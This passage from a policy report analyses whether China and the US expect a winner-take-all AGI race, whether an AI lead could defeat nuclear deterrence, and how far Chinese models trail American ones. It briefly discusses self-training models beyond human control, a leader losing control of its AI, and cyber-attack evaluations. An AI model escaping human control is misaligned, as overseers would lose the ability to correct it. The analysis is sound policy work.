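Xi has complained about the duplication, asking in July 2025 whether every province had to develop industries in AI, computing power and electric cars. In January 2026 he called for a "whole-of-nation" approach but also warned provinces against reckless spending. In October the Party leadership and the State Council issued guidelines that combine wider use of AI with measures to discourage speculative or duplicated investment, according to VOA's *US and China take different paths on super intelligence regulation*. Jamestown sees growing centralization in such policies, and it may be right about the direction. So far, though, the central government seems to be pursuing the ordinary fiscal goal of wasting less money. The five-year plan only calls for officials to assess whether to build very large computing clusters.

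Beijing's chip policy is the most telling evidence that it expects a long contest. After Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H200, Beijing limited imports to protect its own chipmakers. This makes sense if it is preparing for a contest that will last into the 2030s, in which dependence on American chips would be a lasting weakness. A government that thought the next two or three years would settle the matter would be seriously hurting its own chances by limiting those imports.

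The evidence as a whole suggests that Beijing expects a long competition in which it is valuable to be ahead and dangerous to depend on others. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) describes the United States and China as running "very different races". This fairly summarizes their current policies, but it is a less reliable description of what Chinese leaders privately think.

### How a racer could look like a non-racer

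Nobody outside the leadership knows what the Politburo concluded after Zheng's briefing. State media publish short summaries of such sessions, which would not mention a secret program. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* also came out in English, presumably because Beijing wanted foreigners to read it.

A policy document's label can misrepresent the work funded under it. Qian reports that state-backed laboratories present AGI research as part of AI Plus because the leadership has said it wants AI Plus. Money designated for factory automation can therefore go to AGI work, just as money designated for 通用人工智能 (AGI) can go to factory automation.

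The chip shortage is a bigger obstacle to inferring Beijing's beliefs from its behavior, because a Chinese government that badly wanted to race to AGI might be unable to. It would then make its models more efficient, encourage robotics, and say that deployment matters more than the race, as China is doing. Qian suspects that the shortage has also shaped beliefs, since researchers without enough chips have a good reason to prefer theories of AGI in which chips matter less.

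The chip shortage makes Beijing's restraint weaker evidence of what it believes. As an illustration, suppose an American analyst starts out thinking there is a 30 percent chance that Beijing expects a decisive prize. If chips were plentiful, a government with that belief might look this restrained only 20 percent of the time, and a government without it 95 percent of the time. Seeing restraint would then lower the analyst's estimate to about 8 percent. If the shortage makes a government with that belief look restrained 80 percent of the time, the estimate falls only to about 27 percent.

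The shortage doesn't explain everything equally well, however.

| What a state expecting a decisive prize would probably do | What Beijing has done | Could a chip shortage explain the difference? |
|---|---|---|
| Spend heavily on training frontier models | Started a national fund with $8.2 billion | Partly, since money can't buy chips that nobody will sell |
| Gather its chips in one or two projects | Let provinces and companies compete for them | No, because scarcity makes pooling more valuable |
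| Buy every advanced chip available | Limited imports of the H200 | No |
| Keep its best models secret | Let companies release them for anyone to download | Partly, since free models win users whom the companies lack the chips to serve |

The two "no" rows are the main reason to believe that Beijing's restraint is partly a choice. But Beijing's leaders could still expect a decisive prize in 15 years and be building the chip industry they will need by then.

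Beijing's beliefs may also change as Chinese AI improves. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered in 2026 whether Chinese systems were advanced enough to run into the risks Americans were debating, and suggested that developers might need to speed up to find out. Chinese officials might take the idea of a winner-take-all prize more seriously once Chinese laboratories came close to winning it.

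### Signs of a change in 2027

Since a secret program could stay hidden, the most useful signs are ones that would be expensive to fake or hard to conceal.

- *Chips move from many owners to a few.* Beijing might take computing power away from provinces and competing companies and assign it to one laboratory or a small group. Construction of the very large clusters in the five-year plan would count for more if they were reserved for training a single series of models than if anyone could rent them.
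- *Beijing drops its protection of domestic chipmakers.* Buying as many American chips as Washington would sell, at Huawei's expense, would suggest that the leadership had decided the next few years mattered more than self-reliance.
- *AGI gets a deadline, a budget and an agency in charge.* At present it has the verb "explore". A central document that set a date for AGI, as AI Plus sets dates for adoption, would be a big change.
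- *The best models disappear from public view.* Chinese agencies have reportedly discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should still be able to download their models, according to Chatham House, citing the Financial Times. Limits on foreigners alone could be ordinary protection of trade secrets. It would be more worrying if companies also stopped publishing research and offering their strongest models at home.
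- *Party writing describes the intelligence explosion as something to win.* *Qiushi* presented it as a danger to humanity. An article in the same journal arguing that the first country through would dominate the rest would be the most direct evidence of the winner-take-all expectation that Beijing has yet published.

Beijing's treatment of Zhipu will also be evidence of what it believes. According to Chatham House, the official vision of AI governance opposes models that train themselves beyond human control, yet Zhipu has announced a model that would train itself. If regulators demanded limits on that project, they would be giving up some speed for the sake of control. If the state gave Zhipu extra chips instead, that would strongly suggest it was putting speed ahead of control.

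More speeches by executives about AGI, or more local plans with the term in the title, would be weak evidence that Beijing has come to expect a winner-take-all race. Both were common before 2026, when Beijing was still limiting purchases of the chips it would need for such a race.

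## Whether being first would bring a decisive and lasting advantage

The winner-take-all expectation could be true even if neither government holds it. Nobody can test it directly, because no state has superhuman AI. But we can list the steps in each way a lead in AI might produce dominance, and ask which step would take longest.

A lead in AI would be decisive only if it let the leading country remove or get around its rival's nuclear threat. The United States could have far better AI than China, a richer economy and a stronger army, and still be unable to dictate to a country that could destroy American cities. China would face the same limit if it were ahead.

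### The case for the belief

Bostrom and Aschenbrenner both rely on speed, since a head start of months matters only if a lot happens in those months. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, make a detailed case for that speed. They use a standard model from growth economics:

rate of technological progress = α × S^0.75 × A^(−2.4)

S is total research effort, A is the level of technology already reached, and α is a constant. Doubling S less than doubles the rate of progress, because researchers duplicate each other's work. Progress also gets harder as A rises, because people find the easy ideas first.

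With these numbers, research effort must rise about 21-fold to make technology advance ten times as fast. To keep up that pace for a decade, effort must then grow another 40 percent a year, to roughly 620 times the starting level. The conservative scenario assumes no larger training runs and no self-improvement loop. In it, AI research effort first matches all human research effort and then grows fivefold a year for ten years. That is a ten-million-fold increase, far more than a century of progress in a decade would require.

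The formula counts only thinking, but research also needs laboratories, equipment and experiments that nobody can speed up. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that these needs would slow research, but doubt they would slow it enough to prevent a century's worth of progress in ten years.

The argument is about the pace of technology in general, not who leads, but it implies that a short lead would matter more. If technology advanced at ten times the usual pace, a state six months ahead would have a lead equivalent to five years of progress at the usual pace.

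A decisive advantage may not require an intelligence explosion, as Kaj Sotala argued in a 2016 essay, *Decisive strategic advantage without a hard takeoff*, which Rendall and colleagues cite. His main concern was AI gaining power over people, but a similar argument works for states. AI could improve slowly overall and still cross a threshold in one very important ability. Submarine detection may be one such ability. A navy that can find 90 percent of its enemy's missile submarines cannot disarm that enemy, but an improvement that let it find the rest might make that possible.

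### Neutralizing a nuclear deterrent

The World Economic Forum's *How AI could increase the risk of nuclear war* (2018) warned that AI, combined with drones, satellites and other sensors, might let countries find and threaten each other's nuclear forces. Some writers, including Aschenbrenner, now think superintelligence could locate submarines and mobile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defense.

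An attacker would have to find nearly every weapon the other side could use to retaliate, destroy them all at about the same moment, and intercept any that survived. The hardest part is knowing that everything will work the first time. Building and deploying the sensors, missiles and interceptors is probably the slowest step, since it currently requires factories and takes years.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose the defender has 100 warheads and that each one's fate is independent of the others.

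| Warheads the attacker destroys before launch | Survivors it intercepts | Chance that none gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | None | Under 1% |
| 95% | 90% | 61% |
| 99% | None | 37% |
| 99% | 90% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 99% |

Even an attacker that destroys 99 percent of the warheads and intercepts 90 percent of the rest has about a one-in-ten chance of losing at least one city. But the table also supports the believers' best point, which is that an attacker with both a first strike and a missile defense doesn't need either to be close to perfect.

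James Fearon, whose 1995 article described the commitment problem, gives the fullest case against this route in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection that RAND published. He argues that no AI could reliably estimate which row of such a table its owner was in. The operation depends on thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody can rehearse it. (Failures would also tend to come together. If the sensors miss one submarine because of a flaw in their design, they may well miss the others.)

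The defender would also respond, perhaps by adding decoys, hiding warheads, keeping bombers in the air, or programming missiles in advance so that they need no signals after launch. If missile defense became nearly perfect, a desperate state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's territory and leave them there. Fearon seems skeptical that AI could detect all the smuggling as well. Countries do look for ways around missile defenses. Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, for example, is partly a response to American ones.

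How reassuring this is depends on timing. Decoys can be deployed and bombers put in the air fairly quickly, but other countermeasures are slow. Fearon passes on a suggestion that China could put missile submarines in Lake Qinghai, beyond the reach of any enemy navy. The lake is landlocked and about 3,200 meters above sea level, so this would take years of construction. If AI let the attacker advance ten times as fast as usual, slow countermeasures might come too late.

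Fearon's conclusion also applies only to states whose nuclear forces are well prepared. China is more exposed than the United States. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that China had about 600 warheads at the start of 2025, while the United States had more than 5,000. If this route ever works, it will probably work for Washington first, so Beijing has more reason to fear it.

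Fearon doubts that anyone can usefully define superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat that is hard to imagine is not necessarily improbable. They mention the view that people guessing whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power are like gorillas guessing how humans might defeat them.

Fearon offers a partial answer, comparing the debate to Calvinball, the comic-strip game in which players invent rules as they go. He argues that if superintelligence can do anything that physics allows, no defense is worth discussing, but racing to build it makes little sense either, because nobody could trust their own government with such power. He makes one large exception for an AI that could control the minds of leaders and officers, which would defeat every precaution on his list. He thinks such mind control is fanciful, and there is no evidence that AI could do it.

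On balance, Fearon has the stronger argument for any AI whose abilities can be described in advance, but neither side has evidence about AI whose abilities can't be.

### Cyber power

A cyberattack would avoid the need to physically destroy hundreds of weapons. The attacker would have to find flaws in the rival's military networks, get into systems that have no outside connection, stay hidden, and disable all of them at once. Fearon thinks that disabling command systems would have only a temporary effect, so the attacker would still need to launch physical strikes or overthrow the government before the rival recovered. That last step is the slowest, and it brings back most of the problems of an ordinary first strike.

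Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, is an example of software that disables equipment. It reached machines with no internet connection, so isolation is not a complete defense. But it only delayed Iran's program. It probably ruined only about 1,000 centrifuges, which Iran replaced within months.

An AI lead already looks most like a military lead in cyber operations. Anthropic's Mythos model attracted wide attention in 2026 for its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Alvin Graylin of the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, who spent 35 years in technology businesses linked to China, argues in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that such leads are brief. He cites new benchmarks on which OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a public model, performed about as well as Mythos. Because both models are American, his example shows how quickly one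 company can lose its lead to another, but it doesn't show how quickly China could match either of them.

If both countries have strong cyber capabilities, each may even become slightly more cautious, because a general who suspects that an enemy has penetrated his systems will have less confidence in any complicated plan, including a surprise attack. The danger comes when one side has a large advantage. Fearon concedes that a state able to expose every intrusion into its own systems while disabling the enemy's communications could gain a great deal on the conventional battlefield, at least for a while, but he doesn't know whether such capabilities are realistic.

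### Faster weapons development

For AI to bring a military advantage through better weapons, AI must design them, engineers must test them, factories must build them in large numbers, and the armed forces must learn to use them. AI speeds up design the most and the later steps much less. Mass production and training are likely to be the slowest steps, and they involve thousands of small decisions by people who disagree with each other.

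The military is slow to adopt existing AI, even though it is software. Graylin says the Pentagon can take more than 12 months to accredit AI for sensitive national security work. He also cites reports that planners of recent American operations against Iran used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model then 20 months old. With delays that long, a lead of a few months over China would be gone before the military could use it. But the delays are partly a choice, and a government that feared losing everything would shorten them.

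Those who expect a decisive advantage answer doubts about production mainly by pointing to robots. If AI can both design weapons and run factories, they argue, production will speed up too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) are less sure in *Against racing to AGI*. They describe a view, based on the history of earlier general-purpose technologies, that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones. Because robotics has advanced relatively slowly, a lead in AI software may not become a lead in weapons for some time.

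Better weapons can win wars. Drones helped Azerbaijan take Nagorno-Karabakh and helped Ukraine hold back Russia. Aschenbrenner's comparison with the Gulf War is fair but limited, because neither Iraq in 1991 nor Azerbaijan's opponents had nuclear weapons. Fearon expects that against a nuclear power, better weapons would matter mostly in places that are not vital to it. Taiwan may be the most dangerous case. Fearon thinks AI-assisted targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific early in an attack.

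An advantage like that would fall well short of world domination, but it could still cause the country that finished second to lose a war it cared about. A government that rejects the winner-take-all expectation might therefore still estimate W, the loss from finishing second, as quite high.

### Runaway economic growth

If AI can do most work, a state could spend the income from that work on more data centers, robots and power plants, which would produce more income. Its economy might eventually become much larger than its rival's. The slowest steps would be building all this and then turning the wealth into control over another country.

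Growth like this has never happened, so the evidence consists of models and opinion. In a 2023 survey, more than half of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that technology would advance over ten times as fast within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Rendall and colleagues, who cite the survey, add that faster economic growth would follow only if AI overcame the physical limits on resources.

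Fearon argues, using the example of North Korea, that wealth no longer enables a country to conquer a target that can retaliate. The American economy is already roughly a thousand times the size of North Korea's, but the United States has not been able to make North Korea give up its nuclear weapons. By comparison, if two economies started out equal and one grew 30 percent a year while the other grew 5 percent, the first would be about eight times as large after ten years and about 72 times as large after 20. Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which the side that cares more about the stakes may accept more risk and win, even if it is much poorer.

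North Korea is an imperfect test because its conventional weapons also threaten Seoul and China gives it some protection. The richer state also might not need to conquer anyone. It could win over its rival's allies, dominate trade, and pay for the sensors and interceptors that the nuclear route requires. That would still take years, and the rival could notice it happening.

The last three routes could all produce a large advantage, but a country using any of them would eventually have to overcome the threat of retaliation to dominate a nuclear power. Whether the winner-take-all expectation is true therefore depends mainly on the first route.

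### What today's market says about superintelligence

The argument so far assumes that someone gets well ahead. Graylin doubts this, because AI development has no finish line and models are becoming commodities. In 2025, the leading model in data from the coding tool Cursor changed almost every month. Small models that run on a phone now perform about as well as the best models from a year earlier. He argues that as good AI becomes cheap, the advantage moves to whoever uses it best.

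Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, also rejects the idea of a single race. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), he expects an "asymmetric" bipolarity in which the United States leads in the most advanced models and computing power, while China leads in spreading cheaper AI around the world and building it into machines and factories. A lead in one area would not automatically bring a lead in the others. Kahl and Mitre had earlier counted at least five separate races in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*.

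People who expect a decisive advantage have a good reply to both arguments. The price of today's chatbots is weak evidence about superintelligence, just as the market for radium before 1939 was weak evidence about atomic bombs. If AI takes over AI research, the leader may keep its best system to itself and use it to build the next one. Kahl's own figures could support this view. American companies control roughly 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies around 10 percent. He presents computing power as one area of competition among several, but it might matter most if progress comes to depend on how many AI systems each side can run as researchers.

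Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who also co-wrote the paper by Rendall and colleagues, avoid relying on today's market. They imagine AI advancing through numbered levels. Racing makes sense if some level gives its owner dominance over everyone at the level below. But dominance might require reaching level 30 while the rival is still at level 15, and a lead that large is much harder to get because rivals can imitate, steal or sabotage. An intelligence explosion is the obvious way to get so far ahead, but it also makes the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, in which case it would not have won.

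In their game, mutual restraint is worth 3 to each state, mutual racing is worth 1, and a state that holds back while its rival races gets 0. They lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because they think dominance is less certain than believers in a decisive advantage suppose. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

This is technically right but weaker than it sounds, because in the revised game racing is never worse than restraint and is better whenever the rival races. A state with any doubt about its rival's restraint would still race. Doubts about decisive advantage are therefore not enough by themselves, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also need their further argument that deterrence and cooperation can make the rival less likely to race.

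### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945–49

Whether a decisive lead would last is a separate question, and the American nuclear monopoly is the closest historical case.

The United States did not get its way with the Soviet Union even while it was the only country with atomic bombs. In 1946, under the Baruch Plan, it offered to give up its bombs eventually in return for international control of atomic energy, but the Soviet Union refused. In 1948 Communists took power in Czechoslovakia and Stalin blockaded West Berlin. The United States moved B-29 bombers to Britain but broke the blockade mainly by flying in supplies.

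One reason is that the American nuclear monopoly was weaker than it looked. The United States had only nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 in mid-1948. In 1949 an American military committee under General Hubert Harmon studied a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. It concluded that the attack would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent but would not by itself make the country surrender. The Soviet army could probably have overrun much of Western Europe.

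The American nuclear monopoly might still have been decisive if the government had been willing to use it. A few people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war while only the United States had the bomb. President Truman never made that threat. To make the advantage permanent, he would have had to stop the Soviet program by force, and he had less time than his advisers believed. In July 1949 American intelligence thought the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb was mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one the next month.

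Graylin thinks that even a state that built superintelligence first could lose its advantage within weeks or months unless it was ready to attack with an untested system. Whether the advantage lasted would then depend on a political decision to attack as well as on the technology.

AI could turn out differently for two reasons. First, a state with a lead in AI might be able to use its AI to build better AI and so extend the lead, which atomic bombs could not do. Second, Truman could have kept his monopoly only by killing a very large number of people. A state with superintelligence might be able to disable a rival's data centers without killing anyone, which would make the decision much easier. Mateusz, in a LessWrong post for the research group Convergence Analysis, notes that many who want to race are counting on achieving dominance by morally acceptable means. He thinks that would take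 unprecedented power, and he points out that the United States failed to impose its will in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq despite being far stronger. Those wars are an imperfect comparison, since stopping a rival's AI program is easier than governing its people.

The value of a lead also depends on how fast technology advances. At ten times the usual pace, a lead of about five months would equal the American nuclear lead of 1945–49. That lead did not give a cautious government with few bombs a decisive and lasting advantage, but nobody knows how the comparison applies to AI.

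After 1949, by contrast, the United States held a nuclear lead that lasted but was not decisive. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States had roughly eight times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union. President Kennedy still considered an invasion of Cuba extremely dangerous, and he secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey as part of the settlement.

### Acting on a false belief

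A false belief that the winner takes all endangers an agreement as much as a true one, because governments act on the advantage they expect from winning. In another chapter of the Perry World House collection, Karl Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about reaching AGI first matter more for deterrence and stability than the actual consequences of doing so.

Nuclear strategists had the same worry before the current AI boom. RAND workshops in 2017 found that AI could convince countries their nuclear forces were increasingly vulnerable and push them into drastic steps, according to Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018). Rendall and colleagues add that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make a government quick to fire in a crisis. If the belief that being first brings a decisive and lasting advantage is false, both countries could race at great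 cost and end up in a standoff like the Cold War.

Evidence can correct a false belief that being first would bring a decisive and lasting advantage, though good evidence for a true one would only make restraint harder. The most useful evidence would be about the slow steps. If submarines are still as hard to find after several generations of better AI, and decoys still defeat missile defenses, a government has good reason to lower its estimate of W. This evidence would persuade the undecided more than convinced believers, who could always answer that the critical threshold is still ahead.

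Beijing can also reassure itself, without having to trust Washington, by making its nuclear forces harder to destroy. That would lower the W it faces whatever American AI turns out to do. But Washington might see the same missiles and submarines as preparation for a war over Taiwan.

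## The US–China capability gap and how followers catch up

In 2026 the best Chinese models usually performed about as well as the best American models of four to eight months earlier. Most of the Chinese companies that built them are fast followers, which reach the leader's level soon after it does and more cheaply, partly by learning from it.

### Four ways to state the gap

The two countries can look close together or far apart depending on what one counts.

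- *Score difference.* In mid-June 2026 Zhipu's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 60, according to yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*
- *Months behind.* This is how long ago the leader reached the follower's present level. GLM-5.2 matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a model 3.4 months older.
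- *Compute.* In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as Zhipu and its Chinese competitor MiniMax combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a newsletter from a research organization that measures AI progress.
- *Deployment.* In July 2026 the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, were all Chinese, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). They came from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Zhipu.

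Chinese models can score lower than American ones and still be used more, because they are cheap and most office work doesn't require the best model. OpenRouter's data probably overstates the Chinese share of use, though, because most people who use Claude, for example, don't go through OpenRouter.

The gap in scores can also be large when the gap in months is small. When the leader releases a much better model, the score gap grows immediately. The gap in months is counted from the release of the older model that the follower matches, so the new release doesn't change it. This is how GLM-5.2 could be nine points below Fable 5 but only about three months behind.

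The capability gap is usually measured by how many months ago the leader reached the follower's present level. For an agreement, how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level may matter more. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), a pseudonymous blog post, estimated both in July, when the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3. It put Kimi K3 about five months behind on the usual measure, but projected that Chinese models would not match Anthropic's Mythos Preview until around March 2027, 11 months after its launch. That 11-month estimate assumes that current trends continue, and its range is roughly nine to 14 months.

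### Measurements from 2026

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many tests into one score. From 2023 to 2025, every leading model on the index was American, and Chinese models were behind by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. Epoch AI measured the gap on each day as the time since the best American model had scored about the same as, or lower than, that day's best Chinese model.

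In May 2026, Epoch AI compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, whose weights developers keep private. Since January, the best open model had trailed the best closed model by an average of four months and eight points. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 152, Zhipu's GLM-5.1 scored 150 and DeepSeek's older V3.2 scored 146. Each score is uncertain by several points.

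Epoch's May comparison, which put the gap at four months, counted an open model as having caught up unless the closed model was significantly better. If Epoch had required the open model to have the higher score, the gap would have been six months. The estimates therefore don't show that China had cut its lag from seven months to four.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found a larger gap. In April it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on cyber tasks, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and concluded that the model was about eight months behind. CAISI estimates a model's ability from which tasks it solves and how hard they are. On its scale, a 200-point lead means about three times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 would succeed more than 90% of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4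 Pro solves half the time.

GLM-5.2 came out two months after DeepSeek V4 Pro and performed better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that it performed similarly overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and similarly on cyber tasks to Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only cyber skills. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimates that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for open models through most of 2025. The four-month estimate comes from 70 short tasks, and the seven-month estimate comes from simulated attacks on whole networks, including one with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI considers the simulations weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.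 It also warns that the result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the large jump in cyber skill that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

Kimi K3 soon completed the 32-step attack in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. A joint British and American evaluation found that it still trailed the leading American models on cyber tasks by a wide margin, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent when CAISI ran it on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. CAISI had earlier measured 21 percent for GLM-5.2, 41 percent for GPT-5.5 and 57 percent for Mythos Preview.

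The newest figure is from October. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts Zhipu's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier on cyber tasks.

| Source | Comparison | Skills | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, 2023–2025 | General | 7 on average |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, January–May 2026 | General | 4, or 6 by a stricter rule |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | General | About 8 |
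| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | General | About 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Cyber | About 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | General | About 5 on the ECI |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 |

CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also restricts chip sales to China, so it has some interest in showing an American lead. But GLM-5.2 also scored level with Opus 4.6 on AISI's short cyber tasks.

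### How the choice of test changes the answer

DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about two months behind, while CAISI's put it eight months behind. DeepSeek chose which tests to report. CAISI committed to its list in advance and included non-public tests, which developers can't easily train their models to pass.

CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show how much the choice of test matters. On a set of competition mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 99 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 100, so the test could hardly separate them. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two.

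An index's results also depend on how its makers weight the tests. scaling01 calculated that Kimi K3 was only about a month and a half behind on the Artificial Analysis index, which gives more than half its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems. Scores on these tasks give some indication of everyday usefulness, but they are poor predictors of which country will automate AI research first.

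Graylin puts the gap at two to three months but doesn't say which test that figure is based on. It is a plausible figure for the tasks on which Chinese models do best, but an estimate of four to eight months has much better support for general ability.

### What comparisons of public models miss

The gap between open and closed models is a useful stand-in for the gap between China and the United States only because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open and the leading American ones are closed. But Google, OpenAI and Nvidia have released open models, and Alibaba offers some of its models only through its own service. If an American company released a top model for download, the open–closed gap would shrink without China making any progress. If Beijing stopped foreigners from downloading Chinese models, as it has reportedly considered doing, the open–closed gap could grow even while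 Chinese AI improved.

Unreleased models are a bigger problem. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, but the public didn't get a model of similar ability, Fable 5, until June. Dating the American achievement from Fable 5 would therefore understate the lead by about three and a half months. Chinese companies may be holding back models too, but American companies probably hold back more, because they have delayed some models over fears of cyber and biological misuse. In scaling01's view, such delays explain much of China's apparent catch-up.

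### How followers catch up

Chinese developers have much less computing power but have stayed within months of the leaders, so they must be getting more from it or learning from others. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro similar in capability to GPT-5. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that DeepSeek trained it with about a seventh as much computing power, though the figure for GPT-5 is speculative.

Published research is the most open way for followers to catch up. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several companies built their own within months. Just knowing that something works can persuade a rival to invest in it. But a follower still has to train a new model, which might take three months, and the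 leader keeps improving its own models in the meantime. The leader can also copy followers, particularly because Chinese companies usually publish their methods.

In distillation, a follower sends a stronger model a large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens, or pieces of words, this way. By comparison, about 4 billion were enough to give smaller models much of the reasoning ability of DeepSeek's R1.

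Epoch AI's newsletter guesses that distillation can cut the computing power a follower needs severalfold, but probably not tenfold. Small models can't absorb everything a larger model can do. On a mathematics competition where R1 scored 80 percent, a fairly large model distilled from it scored 73 percent and a very small one scored 29 percent. Followers also need their own chips so that their models can learn by trial and error. Graylin doubts that distillation explains much of China's progress and points out that researchers in China publish more than 40 percent of the world's AI papers. That is good evidence that China can do original research, but it doesn't show how much distillation adds.

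Researchers who change jobs take knowledge with them, including knowledge of which experiments failed. These moves probably favor the United States for now. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living, and most Chinese researchers who move to American institutions stay there.

Stealing a model's weights could close the gap on that model at once, because the thief would have the finished model and need only enough chips to run it. Graylin thinks software and know-how are almost impossible to secure. He cites reports that unauthorized people had gained access to Mythos, and the accidental leak of the source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Neither case involved copying a model's weights, so they are only indirect evidence of how easy weights would be to steal.

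Finally, better chips and more efficient models make any given level of ability cheaper over time. In 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year earlier or less. Cheaper hardware helps a follower reach the leader's earlier level, but the leader can buy it too, and the November chip rule may limit how much of it China gets.

### If leaders keep their models or AI does the research

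Catching up would become harder if American companies stopped releasing their best models, or if AI took over much of the research inside those companies.

| Method | If leaders keep their best models private | If AI does the research |
|---|---|---|
| Published research | Works only if they still publish their methods | Mostly fails, unless the leader publishes what its AI finds |
| Distillation | Fails for the private models | Works only on the models that leaders release |
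| Movement of people | Still works | Weakens, since fewer people may understand the methods |
| Theft of weights | Still works and becomes more tempting | Still works, but the thief needs many chips to use the stolen AI for research |
| Cheaper hardware | Still works | Still works, but may be too slow |

Secrecy wouldn't stop a follower from making its own discoveries, and it could still learn where to look from news of a breakthrough. AI-led research would be harder to overcome than secrecy. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, leading companies could use it to widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stayed the same. In April, the newsletter described the gains so far as noticeable at most, but predicted larger ones within a few years.

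Followers caught up quickly when leaders sold access to most of their best models and people did most of the research. That is weak evidence of how quickly they would catch up with a leader that keeps its strongest system for its own use.

### Two opposite effects on an agreement

Fast catch-up makes a victory worth less, because the winner enjoys it for a shorter time. We can calculate how much less with the repeated game from earlier in the report, where a permanent win of 10 per period was worth 100. Suppose instead that the loser eventually catches up, and that both sides then race for 1 per period.

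| How long the win lasts | Value of the win (V) | Highest chance of success (q) at which restraint holds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 periods | 27 | Any |
| 3 periods | 34 | 0.78 |
| 5 periods | 47 | 0.49 |
| 10 periods | 69 | 0.29 |
| Forever | 100 | 0.19 |

But a follower that can catch up quickly is also likely to be close behind, which gives it a better chance of winning if it cheats. If faster catch-up cut the length of a win from ten periods to five, the agreement would survive a rise in q from 0.25 to 0.40 but would fail if q rose to 0.55, even though the prize would be smaller.

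The table also applies only if the loser remains free to catch up. A winner that used its lead to disable the other side's laboratories or weapons would make that lead permanent, but at today's pace of progress, four to eight months is probably too short to do so.

Finishing second is probably less dangerous for the United States than for China. An American company that fell behind could download most Chinese models, read the papers about them and train a successor with far more computing power. A Chinese company depends more on what American companies choose to release. If American companies release less, the Chinese government has more reason to fear that an American victory would last.

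### Testing McGuire's remark

VOA paraphrased McGuire as saying that China remains close enough to believe it can catch up. This is plausible, because Chinese companies have repeatedly reached American milestones within months, and their government can reasonably expect them to reach the next one.

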